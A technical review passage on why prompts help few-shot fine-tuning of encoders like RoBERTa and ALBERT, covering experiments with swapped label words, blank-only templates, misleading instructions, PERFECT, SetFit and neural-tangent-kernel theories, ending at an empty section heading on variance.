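Fine-tuned encoders remain competitive when labelled data is plentiful. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026), they matched or exceeded GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard benchmarks, including SST-2, and were much cheaper and faster to run.

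*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) adapts Le Scao and Rush's idea to measure how many labels a trained encoder needs to overtake Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that assigns probabilities to options the user lists. The number varied widely between datasets. DeBERTa-v3-large with a classifier head needed 100 to 250 labels on hate speech and 2,500 to 5,000 on a dataset with 64 types of request to a home assistant. On another with 150 types of request, it didn't clearly overtake Jev even with all 14,939 training examples. On both request datasets, the models only had to choose among about 20 options. Iqbal and colleagues trained for at least 500 steps, as Mosbach and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues advise, and no run failed.

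*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) replaced the classifiers in 24 published papers with models of the same kind as Jev. A prompt alone was good enough on about a quarter of the test sets. With 500 labels, rewording the questions and recalibrating the probabilities closed most of the remaining gap, about as much as fine-tuning an encoder did. Fine-tuning an open large language model with LoRA on the same labels closed almost all of it.

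A prompted encoder might overtake such models with fewer labels than Iqbal and colleagues' head needed, though it would have to be a different encoder, since DeBERTa-v3 was pretrained to spot replaced words instead of filling blanks. Uddin and colleagues' figures suggest that the prompt would help most on a task like hate speech, where the head caught up at 100 to 250 labels and a prompt still adds a couple of points. On tasks where catching up takes thousands of labels, most of the prompt's advantage is gone by then.

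## Experiments that alter the prompt to find out why it helps

Between 2020 and 2022, several groups tried to separate the effects of a prompt's starting weights, its blank and its wording by corrupting one part at a time and retraining the model.

### Three explanations and their predictions

One explanation for why a prompt helps is that it adds no new random weights. Gao and colleagues argue that the new weights in a classification head are hard to learn from 32 examples.

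Prompts may also help because they make the task match pretraining, with the model again predicting a hidden word at a blank. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero/Few-shot Learners?*, distinguish two mismatches in ordinary fine-tuning. The model must predict a different kind of thing than it did in pretraining (the objective gap), and the input may look unlike its pretraining text (the language discrepancy). A blank closes most of the objective gap, and a natural-sounding template reduces the language discrepancy.

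The remaining explanation is that the label words carry information. "Great" and "terrible" tell the model roughly what the classes are, so it depends less on which examples were labelled. Lu and colleagues favour this view. To show how much a classification head depends on its examples, they fine-tuned a Chinese RoBERTa on five samples of 32 posts from one sentiment dataset. Accuracy was 99.2% with one sample and 49.9% with another, a gap they attribute to unrepresentative examples. However, 49.9% is no better than guessing, and they used a learning rate of 0.0001, five times the usual peak for BERT. Some of these runs may have failed to train, as BERT's did in 2020.

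The explanations make different predictions about altered prompts.

| Alteration | If avoiding new weights is what helps | If the match with pretraining is what helps | If the words' meaning is what helps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated or swapped label words | No loss | Little loss | A loss, larger for swapped words |
| New random vectors instead of label words | The benefit disappears | Little loss | A large loss |
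| No template, only a blank | No loss | Little loss, unless natural wording matters | Some loss |
| A misleading instruction | No loss | Little loss | Worse than no instruction |

### Swapped label words

Gao and colleagues kept the template "It was ____." on SST-2 and changed only the label words. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over their usual five draws.

| Words for positive / negative | Accuracy |
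| --- | --- |
| great / terrible | 92.7 (0.9) |
| good / bad | 92.5 (1.0) |
| cat / dog | 91.5 (1.4) |
| dog / cat | 86.2 (5.4) |
| terrible / great | 83.2 (6.9) |
| Classifier head | 81.4 (3.8) |

None of these word pairs adds new weights, yet the spread with "terrible / great" is 7.7 times the spread with "great / terrible", far more than chance would plausibly produce with five draws. The swapped pair also varied more than the head, although that difference could be chance. Neither the absence of new weights nor the blank can by itself explain why the ordinary prompt is stable, because both are the same for every pair and only the meaning of the words changes.

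Before training, "great / terrible" classifies 83.6% of the reviews correctly, so swapping the two words must give 16.4%. Training on the 32 examples then has to reverse the model's initial predictions, and how well this works seems to depend heavily on which examples are used. Even so, after training, the swapped prompt was about as accurate as the classification head.

"Cat" and "dog" are not neutral either, since exchanging them lowered the score by five points and made the results much less stable. Gao and colleagues say they don't know why RoBERTa treats "cat" as the more positive word. Any two words will probably work better assigned to the classes one way than the other, so "meaningless" label words can help or hurt by luck.

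On SNLI, Gao and colleagues reassigned the label words so that "Maybe" meant entailment, "No" meant neutral and "Yes" meant contradiction. Accuracy fell from 77.2% to 60.6%, which was still above the 48.4% reached with a classification head. The prompt therefore kept about 40% of its advantage on SNLI even though the word for every class was wrong, but it kept very little on SST-2.

### Random names and invented words

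Le Scao and Rush replaced the label words with random first names and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The table compares this altered prompt with a classification head and with the original prompt, using their measure of how many labelled examples a method saves.

| Task | Advantage of names over a head | Advantage of real words over names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 3,355 ± 612 | 150 ± 252 |
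| BoolQ | 453 ± 90 | 299 ± 81 |
| MultiRC (questions about a paragraph) | 309 ± 320 | 74 ± 56 |
| CB | 12 ± 1 | 78 ± 2 |
| WiC | −70 ± 160 | −354 ± 166 |
| RTE | −122 ± 62 | 404 ± 68 |

When first names replace the prompt's label words, the prompt keeps about 96% of its advantage over a classifier head on MNLI and about 13% on CB, while on RTE it does worse than the head. Le Scao and Rush suggest that with enough data, the model learns what the names stand for and still benefits from the template.

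The MNLI result is weaker evidence about few-shot training than it seems, because the measure includes accuracies that take thousands of examples to reach. A delay of 150 examples is small on that scale, but it's three times the size of a training set with 16 examples per class. CB has at most 250 training examples and RTE about 2,500, so the extra examples needed to learn arbitrary words make up a much larger share of the comparison.

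First names still have pretrained vectors. *Do Prompts Solve NLP Tasks Using Natural Language?* (2022) reports a harsher test that added one new token per class to RoBERTa-large's vocabulary, each with a random starting vector. The prompt then had as many new random weights as a head. The template and number of examples were the same as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

| Task | Head | New random tokens | Real label words |
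| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | 81.4 (3.8) | 91.5 (1.3) | 92.6 (0.6) |
| MR | 76.9 (5.9) | 84.7 (1.5) | 87.1 (1.9) |
| CR | 75.8 (3.2) | 86.5 (4.7) | 90.7 (0.9) |
| MPQA | 72.0 (3.8) | 73.5 (6.6) | 84.5 (2.3) |

If new random weights were the main problem with heads, the invented tokens should have done no better than a head. On the three review tasks, they kept between 70% and 90% of the prompt's gain, which is strong evidence against that explanation, but on MPQA they lost nearly all of it. Results on CR and MPQA also varied less with real words than with invented tokens, so meaningful label words seem to improve both stability and accuracy.

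### Templates reduced to a blank

Changing the template can matter even if the label words stay the same. Gao and colleagues tried five templates on SNLI, all with the label words "Yes", "Maybe" and "No".

| Template | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| "first? ____, second" | 77.2 (3.7) |
| "first. ____, second" | 76.2 (3.3) |
| "first? ____ second" | 74.9 (3.0) |
| "first second ____" | 65.8 (2.4) |
| "second? ____, first" | 62.9 (4.1) |
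| Classifier head | 48.4 (4.8) |

Moving the blank to the end lowers the score by 11 points, and reversing the sentences lowers it by 14. None of these templates describes the task, so the drop can't come from a missing instruction. "Yes" simply fits better between a question and a statement that follows from it. All five layouts still score at least 14 points higher than the head, and the spread hardly changes, unlike when the words were swapped on SST-2.

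Le Scao and Rush concluded from their own runs that the choice of prompt usually matters less than the random seed. They compared sensible prompts that Schick and Schütze had written, whereas Gao and colleagues included layouts one would expect to work poorly, so both findings can be right.

Logan, Balažević and colleagues removed the template in *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters* (2021). Their "null prompt" contains only the input and a blank, and keeps the usual label words. The table gives average scores for RoBERTa-large over ten samples, with 16 training examples per class.

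| Task | Head | Hand-written prompt | Blank only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ | 51.0 | 63.9 | 59.9 |
| CB (F1) | 74.3 | 90.6 | 91.2 |
| MNLI | 39.4 | 66.5 | 61.6 |
| MRPC (F1) | 77.8 | 74.1 | 76.1 |
| QNLI | 58.2 | 57.4 | 65.8 |
| QQP (F1) | 61.9 | 62.9 | 65.9 |
| RTE | 54.5 | 68.8 | 54.6 |
| SST-2 | 72.9 | 92.6 | 83.8 |

Averaged over the eight tasks, the head scores 61.3, the full prompt 72.1 and the bare blank 69.9. A blank with suitable label words therefore provides about four fifths of the gain. Logan and colleagues also replaced the label words with random vocabulary tokens, so that no part of the prompt was designed by a person. This version still beat the head significantly on three tasks with RoBERTa and on five with ALBERT. They conclude that part of the benefit comes from predicting at a blank with the pretrained output layer.

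RTE is an exception, because removing its template erased the whole gain, a loss of 14 points. The template was only a question mark, a separator and a comma, which contain no information about entailment but make the input look more like a question followed by an answer. The loss is therefore easier to explain by the language discrepancy that Lu and colleagues describe than by missing information about the task.

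The evidence on SST-2 is less consistent. *Do Prompts Solve NLP Tasks Using Natural Language?* reports 92.7% for the bare blank with "great" and "terrible", the same as the full prompt, while Logan and colleagues found that the bare blank scored nine points lower. Both used RoBERTa-large with 16 examples per class, so differences in the samples or the training settings must have a large effect on the result.

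Natural wording isn't always necessary. The same 2022 paper compares sentences such as "It was ____." with code-like labels such as "Sentiment: ____". The labels had a higher average and a smaller spread on all eight tasks, although most of the differences were small. Logan and colleagues had less success with this style. The prompts that they wrote by intuition, which used labelled fields for the entailment tasks, did noticeably worse on average than prompts from earlier work. (They note that earlier researchers may have tuned theirs on large validation sets.)

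### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

If the model uses a template as an instruction, a wrong instruction should make it perform worse. Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested this in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* with more than 30 templates for entailment. They trained ALBERT on four sets of examples sampled from RTE, always with "yes" and "no" as label words. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across all templates of each kind, with 32 examples in total.

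| Kind of template | Example of the added text | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct instruction | "Are we justified in saying that" | 69.3 (6.4) |
| Irrelevant sentence | "Single-family zoning is bad for American cities." | 72.1 (2.4) |
| Instruction for an unrelated task | "Is this a sports news?" | 70.6 (3.4) |
| Instruction for a related task | "Can that be paraphrased as" | 63.5 (6.7) |
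| No added text | | 64.1 (3.9) |

Prompts with correct instructions did not perform significantly better than irrelevant prompts, such as a remark about zoning, at any training size from 4 to 256 examples. Asking whether the text was sports news did not significantly reduce performance either.

The question about paraphrase did hurt performance, as one would expect if the model partly followed it. One text can follow from another without paraphrasing it, so the question would often call for the wrong answer. But T0, a larger model trained on hundreds of written prompts, didn't show the same pattern. It did worse with instructions for unrelated tasks than with instructions for related ones.

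The punctuation in the irrelevant templates may also have helped. Each template put the second text in quotation marks, with a question mark just before the blank. When Webson and Pavlick removed these marks, ALBERT's accuracy with irrelevant templates dropped substantially, while its accuracy with correct instructions didn't change significantly. Either the punctuation or the wording of a correct instruction may be enough to show that an answer such as "yes" comes next. If so, the irrelevant templates helped because they resembled a question in ordinary text. That fits the explanation that prompts help by matching the pretraining task better than the explanation that the model follows them as instructions.

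The label words mattered far more. With one of the correct instructions and 32 examples, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered ALBERT's median accuracy by 22 points. Learning was much slower with pairs such as "cat" and "dog", and also with "agree" and "disagree", even though their meanings suit the task.

ALBERT was barely better than chance on RTE before fine-tuning, so a good first guess doesn't fully explain this effect, as it does on SST-2. One possibility is that the model initially gives "yes" too much or too little probability overall, but still gives it more when the second text follows from the first. Its accuracy would then be near chance, and a few examples would be enough to correct the imbalance. With "yes" and "no" exchanged, the model would first have to unlearn the link between "yes" and the second text following from the first.

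### Whether the model understands the prompt

The strongest argument that the model understands its instructions starts from these differences. ALBERT learned significantly faster with correct instructions than with questions about paraphrase or with no added text, so it was not ignoring the template. Equal accuracy with correct and irrelevant instructions also proves little once training has begun, because the 32 solved examples specify the task too, and a person who had seen them might reasonably ignore an irrelevant instruction.

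A newer encoder can also use information that appears only in the prompt. Clavié and colleagues gave their instruction-trained ModernBERT exam questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with the options marked A to D. The model answered by filling in a blank with a letter. Without training on MMLU questions, it got 43% right, compared with 25% for guessing. The letters mean nothing by themselves, so the model has to connect each one with the option next to it.

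The strongest counterevidence comes from T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets. Without any labelled examples, it got 78% of RTE right when the template asked whether the text was grammatical, the same accuracy as with a proper instruction. The RTE texts are all grammatical, so a model that followed the question would always answer "yes" and score 52.7%. T0++ had no labelled examples that could have corrected the instruction, but it had been trained on many other tasks and may have recognised the layout.

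Webson and Pavlick also point to how slowly models learn arbitrary label words. They cite an experiment in which adults, without verbal instructions, learned to match larger and smaller quantities to arbitrary shapes with 60% accuracy within 18 trials. Many model runs with arbitrary words struggled to reach 60% even with 64 examples and a correct instruction. But the tasks are very different, and Webson and Pavlick rely on intuition for their claims about how people would respond to the misleading templates.

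The evidence suggests that few-shot masked models use which words tend to fit the blank, given the surrounding text. There is little sign that they follow the template as an instruction. This also explains why "yes" works better than "agree", which is close in meaning here but a much less common reply to a question.

### Methods without a written prompt

If instructions matter so little, few-shot fine-tuning should work without them. *PERFECT* (Karimi Mahabadi, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2022) adds one or more blanks to the input but uses no template or label words. It freezes RoBERTa-large and trains adapters, small modules inserted into the model's layers, along with a new vector for each class at each blank. These class vectors start at random values very close to zero. To classify a new text, PERFECT compares the text's vector at the blank with the average vector of each class's training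 examples and picks the class with the nearest average.

The experiments tested the method on 12 tasks with 16 examples per class, using four seeds on each of five samples. The figures are the mean, the worst run and the standard deviation, each averaged over six tasks.

| Method | Single texts | Pairs of texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier head | 76.0 / 67.3 / 3.4 | 63.3 / 56.4 / 4.2 |
| Prompts, averaged over several per task | 80.5 / 69.9 / 2.8 | 65.0 / 51.2 / 5.6 |
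| Best prompt for each task | 80.8 / 74.2 / 2.4 | 68.1 / 56.6 / 4.9 |
| PERFECT | 81.6 / 75.8 / 2.1 | 69.6 / 60.5 / 4.2 |

PERFECT slightly outperforms the best handwritten prompts, and its results vary a little less. They vary much less than the results for the average prompt, partly because the average-prompt figure also includes differences between prompts. The paper ran four seeds on each sampled training set, so it could have separated seed variance from sampling variance, but it reports a single standard deviation over all 20 runs.

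PERFECT trains about 3.3 million weights, most of them new, compared with two or three thousand for a classification head, yet PERFECT's results are at least as stable. Starting the class vectors from random values gave slightly higher averages than starting them from real label words, which Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues attribute to the advantage of starting near zero. New random weights therefore don't seem harmful in themselves, as resetting BERT's top layers had already suggested.

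Removing the adapters and training the whole model gives an even closer comparison. This version is much like an ordinary head, except that the new vectors act on a blank instead of on h_CLS. It averaged 74.7% over the 12 tasks, compared with 69.7% for the ordinary head and about 74.5% for the best written prompts. Using the blank therefore seems to account for most of the average gain, although this version also had a different loss and the nearest-average rule. Stability improved much less, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points compared with 3.8 for the head. With the adapters it was 3.1, so training fewer weights may help to narrow the spread (why small updates might matter is discussed under theories of prompting).

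SetFit, introduced in *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts* (Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues, 2022), is a two-step method that also uses no blank. It starts from a sentence encoder, a model given extra training to place sentences with similar meanings close together.

1. Form pairs from the labelled texts and train the encoder to move pairs from the same class together and pairs from different classes apart. Sixteen texts give 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 possible pairs, so the training set grows without any new labels.
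2. Freeze the encoder and fit a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to its vectors.

Tunstall and colleagues compared SetFit against PERFECT, RoBERTa-large with a head, and ADAPET, a variant of PET that uses written prompts. The table gives averages over five tasks and ten samples, with the average standard deviation in brackets.

| Method | 8 examples per class | 64 examples per class |
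| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier head | 43.0 (5.2) | 69.7 (7.8) |
| PERFECT | 48.7 (6.0) | 72.7 (1.9) |
| ADAPET | 58.3 (3.6) | 73.8 (2.2) |
| SetFit | 62.3 (4.9) | 75.3 (1.3) |

SetFit has the highest average at both sizes, but with eight examples per class its results vary more than those of the prompted model, ADAPET. PERFECT scores ten points below ADAPET with eight examples per class and almost matches it with 64. This fits the view that the words' meaning matters most when labels are scarcest, though ADAPET also used a different pretrained model (ALBERT). The head's large spread at 64 comes mostly from two tasks, with standard deviations of 12 and 17 points, apparently because some runs were very poor.

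SetFit also uses a different encoder from RoBERTa, so its lead doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the prompt. The lead does suggest a broader version of the match with pretraining, that the classifier should use a vector that earlier training has already made informative. This includes RoBERTa's vector at a blank and a sentence encoder's summary vector, but not RoBERTa's h_CLS, which its pretraining never used.

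Recent results with sentence encoders support this version. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) compares SetFit with LoRA plus a new head on two datasets with 77 and 150 classes. SetFit did better at every training size, which the paper attributes to large heads being hard to train from scratch. But a new linear classifier on frozen vectors did worse than SetFit with two examples per class and overtook it as the number of examples grew. *Signals and Queries* (2026) likewise found that with 20 examples per classifier, SetFit did no better than logistic regression on the same encoder without fine-tuning.

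A new head can therefore learn from a few examples if its input is already informative and stays fixed. In that case, logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so the head's random starting weights can affect the result only if the encoder is being trained at the same time.

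## Theories of why a prompt makes few-shot fine-tuning easier

When an encoder and a new head train together, the head's random starting weights set the direction in which the first updates push the encoder. A short calculation shows this, and the most developed theory of prompting builds on a quantity from that calculation. Most of the theories concern accuracy or how training proceeds, and hardly any result proves that scores vary less across seeds or samples with prompting.

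### The first push on the encoder

Suppose a task has two classes, 0 and 1, with class vectors w0 and w1. Let h be the encoder's output vector, which is h_CLS with a head and h_MASK with a prompt. With s = (w1 − w0) · h, the softmax formula for the probability of class 1 simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

For an example with label y, the cross-entropy loss is L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to s is p − y, and the derivative of s with respect to h is w1 − w0, so the chain rule gives

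∂L/∂h = (p − y)(w1 − w0)

Training moves h against this gradient, and the gradient of every weight in the encoder depends on it. The factor p − y is the model's error on the example, and w1 − w0 sets the line along which h moves.

With a new head, w1 − w0 is the difference between two random vectors. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions are nearly orthogonal (typical cosine 0.03), so two seeds push the encoder in nearly unrelated directions. The score s usually starts small, which puts p near 0.5 whatever the text. With a prompt, w1 − w0 is u_great − u_terrible for every seed, and p may already favour the correct label. The table shows the calculation for a positive review (y = 1).

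| Starting point | p | p − y | Direction of the push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New head | 0.5 | −0.5 | Different for each seed |
| Prompt that leans the right way | 0.9 | −0.1 | Fixed by pretraining |
| Prompt that leans the wrong way | 0.1 | −0.9 | Fixed by pretraining |

This is only an illustration. It covers one example at the first step, after which the head starts to learn too. The word vectors may also be longer or shorter than random ones, which changes the size of the gradient. Adam rescales gradients, so its steps stay the same size if all gradients are five times smaller. A good first guess therefore doesn't by itself make the updates smaller.

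Earlier experiments also limit how much the random direction can explain. In the grid of Dodge and colleagues, fixing the head removed only about 9% of the variance on RTE. On film and product reviews, the prompt kept most of its gain when the label words had random vectors.

### Fine-tuning as a kernel method

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) investigate why training more than 100 million weights on a few dozen examples does not simply lead to overfitting, and why a prompt matters so much. They use the neural tangent kernel, a tool that Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018 to study extremely wide networks with random starting weights.

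Let f(x; θ) be the model's score for text x with weights θ, such as the score s above, and let θ₀ be the pretrained weights. The kernel measures the similarity of two texts by comparing their gradients:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

If K(x, x′) is large, a training step on x′ also changes the score of x a lot. Training shows "kernel behaviour" if two approximations hold.

- Linearisation: when the weights change a little, the score changes by about the gradient times the change in the weights.
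- Fixed features: the gradient ∇f(x; θ) stays about the same throughout training.

Now take one step of plain gradient descent on a training text x_t. The weights change by −η χ_t ∇f(x_t), where η is the learning rate and χ_t is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score, which in the two-class example is p − y. Linearisation turns this into a change in the score of any other text x, and fixed features allow the use of the original gradients:

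change in f(x) ≈ −η χ_t K(x, x_t)

Adding up all the steps gives a final score of f(x; θ₀) + Σ_i α_i K(x, x_i), with one coefficient α_i for each training example. For a two-class task with 32 labelled examples, training therefore means choosing 32 coefficients. These can fit the labels even if all 32 are wrong, so the model can still overfit, but the similarities K(x, x_i) between texts come entirely from pretraining.

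Adam needs a different kernel because it rescales the gradients. On the first step, Adam with bias correction moves every weight by the learning rate times the sign of its gradient. Malladi and colleagues treat early training with Adam as if every step worked this way and derive a kernel that uses gradient signs.

### When the theory predicts kernel behaviour

The main theorem states that prompt-based fine-tuning approaches kernel behaviour as the network becomes infinitely wide. It rests on these assumptions:

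1. The task is "natural". For every example, the output derivative χ of the pretrained model tends to zero as the model gets wider, so an infinitely wide model with this prompt would solve the task without any fine-tuning.
2. The network consists of operations such as matrix multiplications, smooth functions applied to each number, and averages. Transformers, the family to which BERT and RoBERTa belong, qualify.
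3. The internal values and the output neither blow up with width nor become so small that training can't change the output.
4. For Adam, the sign approximation holds, in a slightly smoothed form, and the fine-tuning learning rate shrinks in proportion to the largest χ.

A small linear network shows why the size of χ matters. Let f(x) = VᵀWUx, and train the matrices W and U while V stays fixed. After one step, the score has changed by

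VᵀΔW Ux + VᵀW ΔU x + VᵀΔW ΔU x

Both ΔW and ΔU are proportional to χ, so the first two terms, which make up the linear approximation, are proportional to χ, and the last term is proportional to χ². If the error χ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the linear part shrinks fivefold and the last term shrinks 25-fold. A random head can't satisfy the first assumption, because its errors stay large however wide the pretrained network is.

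Under Adam, the small updates come partly from Malladi and colleagues' assumption that the learning rate is low, since the sign of a gradient doesn't depend on its size. They defend this assumption by noting that, in practice, the best learning rates for fine-tuning are lower than those for pretraining.

There is little direct evidence that real tasks are natural in this sense. Malladi and colleagues compared the average output derivative of untrained prompts in RoBERTa-base (vectors of 768 numbers) and RoBERTa-large (1,024). A fifty-fifty guess gives 0.5. From the smaller model to the larger, the average fell from 0.32 to 0.25 on MR, stayed at 0.32 on SST-2 and 0.48 on QNLI, and rose from 0.49 to 0.52 on QQP. The larger model also has more layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate width, and two sizes are too few to establish a limit.

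### Tests on 14 tasks

Malladi and colleagues computed the kernel from the pretrained model, fitted a classifier with it, and compared that classifier with real fine-tuning. They used RoBERTa-base and the hand-written prompts of Gao and colleagues on 14 tasks, with five samples for each task. The kernel classifier consistently came close to prompt-based fine-tuning on 12 tasks, and fine-tuning itself showed kernel behaviour on 8 of those.

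These counts depend on thresholds the researchers picked by hand. The kernel "solved" a task if it reached 90% of the fine-tuned score. Linearisation counted as holding if a linearised model improved on the untrained prompt by at least half as much as fine-tuning did. Features counted as fixed if the kernel's entries changed on average by less than twice their original size. This last threshold is lenient, but most tasks were well below it. On SST-2 with 16 examples per class, the average change was 0.39.

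The comparison with heads is more informative because each head started from weights already trained on the frozen encoder, which rules out random starting weights as an explanation for the difference. The table gives average scores after fine-tuning with plain gradient descent on 64 examples per class.

| Task | Head, fine-tuned | Head, kernel | Prompt, fine-tuned | Prompt, kernel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
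| SST-2 | 85.6 | 77.7 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| MR | 83.4 | 73.6 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| CR | 92.7 | 82.6 | 94.3 | 93.7 |
| QQP (F1) | 64.8 | 48.4 | 69.2 | 66.4 |
| RTE | 53.6 | 50.0 | 68.9 | 66.5 |
| QNLI | 65.4 | 54.4 | 72.8 | 67.3 |
| MNLI | 50.0 | 42.6 | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| SNLI | 61.9 | 50.1 | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| TREC | 86.8 | 81.9 | 93.2 | 77.8 |

The largest contrast was on QQP, where the kernel fell 16 points short of fine-tuning with a head and 3 points short with a prompt. The 16-point gap is uncertain, because the kernel's score with a head had a standard deviation of 19.3 points over the five samples. The review tasks give better evidence. With only 16 examples per class, the gap on SST-2 was 17 points with a head and less than one with a prompt, and on CR it was 19 points with a head and almost zero with a prompt.

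Across all 14 tasks with 64 examples per class, the gap between fine-tuning and the kernel method averages 7.6 points with a head and 4.0 with a prompt. So a prompt tends to make fine-tuning more like a kernel method, but the average effect is smaller than in the best cases.

### Where the kernel account fails

On TREC, by contrast, the kernel falls further short of fine-tuning with a prompt (15 points) than with a head (5 points). Malladi and colleagues attribute this to the template, which adds little more than a colon and may not make clear that the model should name the type of answer a question requires.

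The entailment tasks are harder to reconcile with the theory. On MNLI and SNLI the untrained prompt is far better than guessing, so fine-tuning should need only a small adjustment. But with 16 examples per class, the linearised model scored 43.6% on MNLI, below the untrained prompt's 48.1%, while real fine-tuning with Adam reached 56.8%. On RTE and QNLI the untrained prompt is close to chance, yet the kernel comes near the fine-tuned score. After seeing the results, Malladi and colleagues suggested that "Maybe" links two sentences ungrammatically and that many QNLI questions don't have a yes or no answer, and they call the pattern a deeper mystery.

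Entailment is also where prompts help most. On SNLI with 16 examples per class, the prompt raised the fine-tuned score from 41.3% to 65.7%, but it did not produce kernel behaviour, so the theorem doesn't explain the gain.

Accuracy on reviews does not depend on kernel behaviour either. When Malladi and colleagues reduced the SST-2 template to a bare blank, the kernel's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 78.3%, but fine-tuning's fell only from 89.0% to 88.1%. The standard deviation for fine-tuning was 0.7 points with the blank and 1.5 with the full template. With only the blank, the model apparently had to change more during training, but this did not make its results much less accurate or more variable.

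The kernel explanation is also limited by training length, because the sign approximation describes early training with Adam and few-shot runs often last 1,000 steps. On AG News, the kernel could solve the task, but Adam worked best at a learning rate high enough to take fine-tuning out of the kernel regime.

### Later work on nearly linear training

Researchers have since studied how to bring about nearly linear training instead of waiting for it to occur. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² for moving away from the pretrained weights. For a squared-error loss and a network whose output changes at a limited rate near θ₀, they bound how far training can move the weights by time t:

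‖θ_t − θ₀‖ ≤ 2 · Lip(f) · ‖f(X; θ₀) − Y‖ · (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

Lip(f) is the limit on the rate of change, and f(X; θ₀) − Y contains the pretrained model's errors on the training examples. Reducing those errors to a fifth reduces the bound to a fifth, which supports the intuition behind the two-class example, though for a different loss. Without the penalty, the last factor becomes t and the bound grows throughout training. A related bound limits the distance between the fine-tuned model and its linearised version.

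The experiments use LoRA and don't compare prompts with heads. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also warn that a very strong penalty can hurt accuracy. Zhang and colleagues had found no noticeable gain from such a penalty in BERT once they corrected Adam, so making training more linear does not necessarily improve it.

A head can also start with good predictions if it is trained alone before being trained together with the encoder. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, split the kernel into two parts to explain why this two-stage method works better than either stage alone. After the first stage, the head's predictions are accurate and its weights are larger, and both changes help to preserve the pretrained features. The larger weights help because a longer w1 − w0 turns a small movement of h into a large change in the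 score, so the encoder needs to change less. Such a head shares two advantages of a prompt, an informed direction and a smaller initial error, but both have to come from the few labelled examples.

In some theories, fine-tuning may show kernel behaviour even with a random head. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) attaches a head with random Gaussian weights to a pretrained network and proves that the kernel converges to a fixed formula as the width grows. The proof uses a particular scaling of the weights, and an infinite-width result gives little information about how much the kernel still varies by chance at 768 or 1,024 dimensions. Researchers also still use the kernel view for much larger models. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) applies it to training through a single token position and reports supporting measurements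 on LLaMA-3-8B, which has eight billion weights.

### Why predicting words helps with classification

The kernel theory assumes that a good prompt turns classification into a version of pretraining. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) developed this idea earlier for models that predict the next word, in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*. ":)" is more likely to follow a favourable film review and ":(" an unfavourable one, so comparing their probabilities classifies the review. But the model usually puts most of its probability on words that start a new sentence, such as "The". Adding "This movie is" after the review shifts the probability towards adjectives like "good" and "boring".

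Comparing word probabilities is a special case of a linear classifier, which multiplies each word's probability by a weight and adds the results. Saunshi and colleagues call a task (τ, B)-natural if such a classifier, with no weight larger than B, achieves a loss of at most τ using the true word probabilities. A real language model has imperfect probabilities. If its pretraining loss is within ε of the best possible, they prove that the classification loss is at most

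τ + √(2B²ε / γ)

where γ is smaller the rarer texts like those in the task are in the pretraining data. A prompt can help by lowering B. If a telling word has a probability of only 0.01, the classifier needs a weight of 100 to turn it into a score of 1. If the prompt raises the probability to 0.2, a weight of 5 is enough, and the second term becomes 20 times smaller.

The bound is more useful for showing which factors matter than for predicting a score. With B = 5 and γ = 0.001, the second term drops below 1 only if ε is under 0.00002, which is far closer to optimal than one would expect a real model to be. Saunshi and colleagues give a refined version that can be less pessimistic.

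Their tests with a small GPT-2 model support the basic idea. A linear classifier that used the probabilities of at most 30 relevant words scored 82.6% on SST without a prompt and 85.4% with one. A classifier that used the model's full output vector scored 87.5% without a prompt and 89.4% with one. The classifiers were trained on about 6,900 examples, and the model's weights stayed fixed, so the results show accuracy with plenty of labels and don't measure variance.

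Wei, Xie and Ma (2021), in *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?*, analyse masked models directly and ask whether a simple classifier on top of the model's predictions can recover the label. They assume that the text is generated by a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes from word to word and each state has its own probabilities of producing each word. They also assume that the label depends on the state at the start of the text and that the pretrained model predicts masked words perfectly.

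Wei and colleagues prove that a linear head can recover the probability of each state from the model's word predictions if no state's word probabilities are a weighted combination of those of other states. This condition fails if, for example, state A produces "great" 90% of the time and "terrible" 10%, state B does the reverse, and state C produces each half the time. A prediction of 50% for "great" could then mean that the text is certainly in state C or that A and B are equally likely, and a linear head can't distinguish the two. The condition also fails whenever there are more states than words in the vocabulary, which Wei and colleagues consider realistic.

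A prompt weakens the requirement. If the prompt rules out state C, the same prediction can only mean that A and B are equally likely. With a prompt, the theorem requires the word probabilities to be independent in this sense only for the states that matter to the task, and it adds a technical condition on how the states follow one another. In tests on artificial text, prompts kept working where a head alone did poorly.

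The prompt in this theorem, however, is a trainable vector rather than a phrase such as "It was ____.", and it is used with a trained head and a frozen encoder. The theorem also shows only that a correct classifier exists, not that 32 examples are enough to find it or that another 32 would lead to the same one.

### Results about variance

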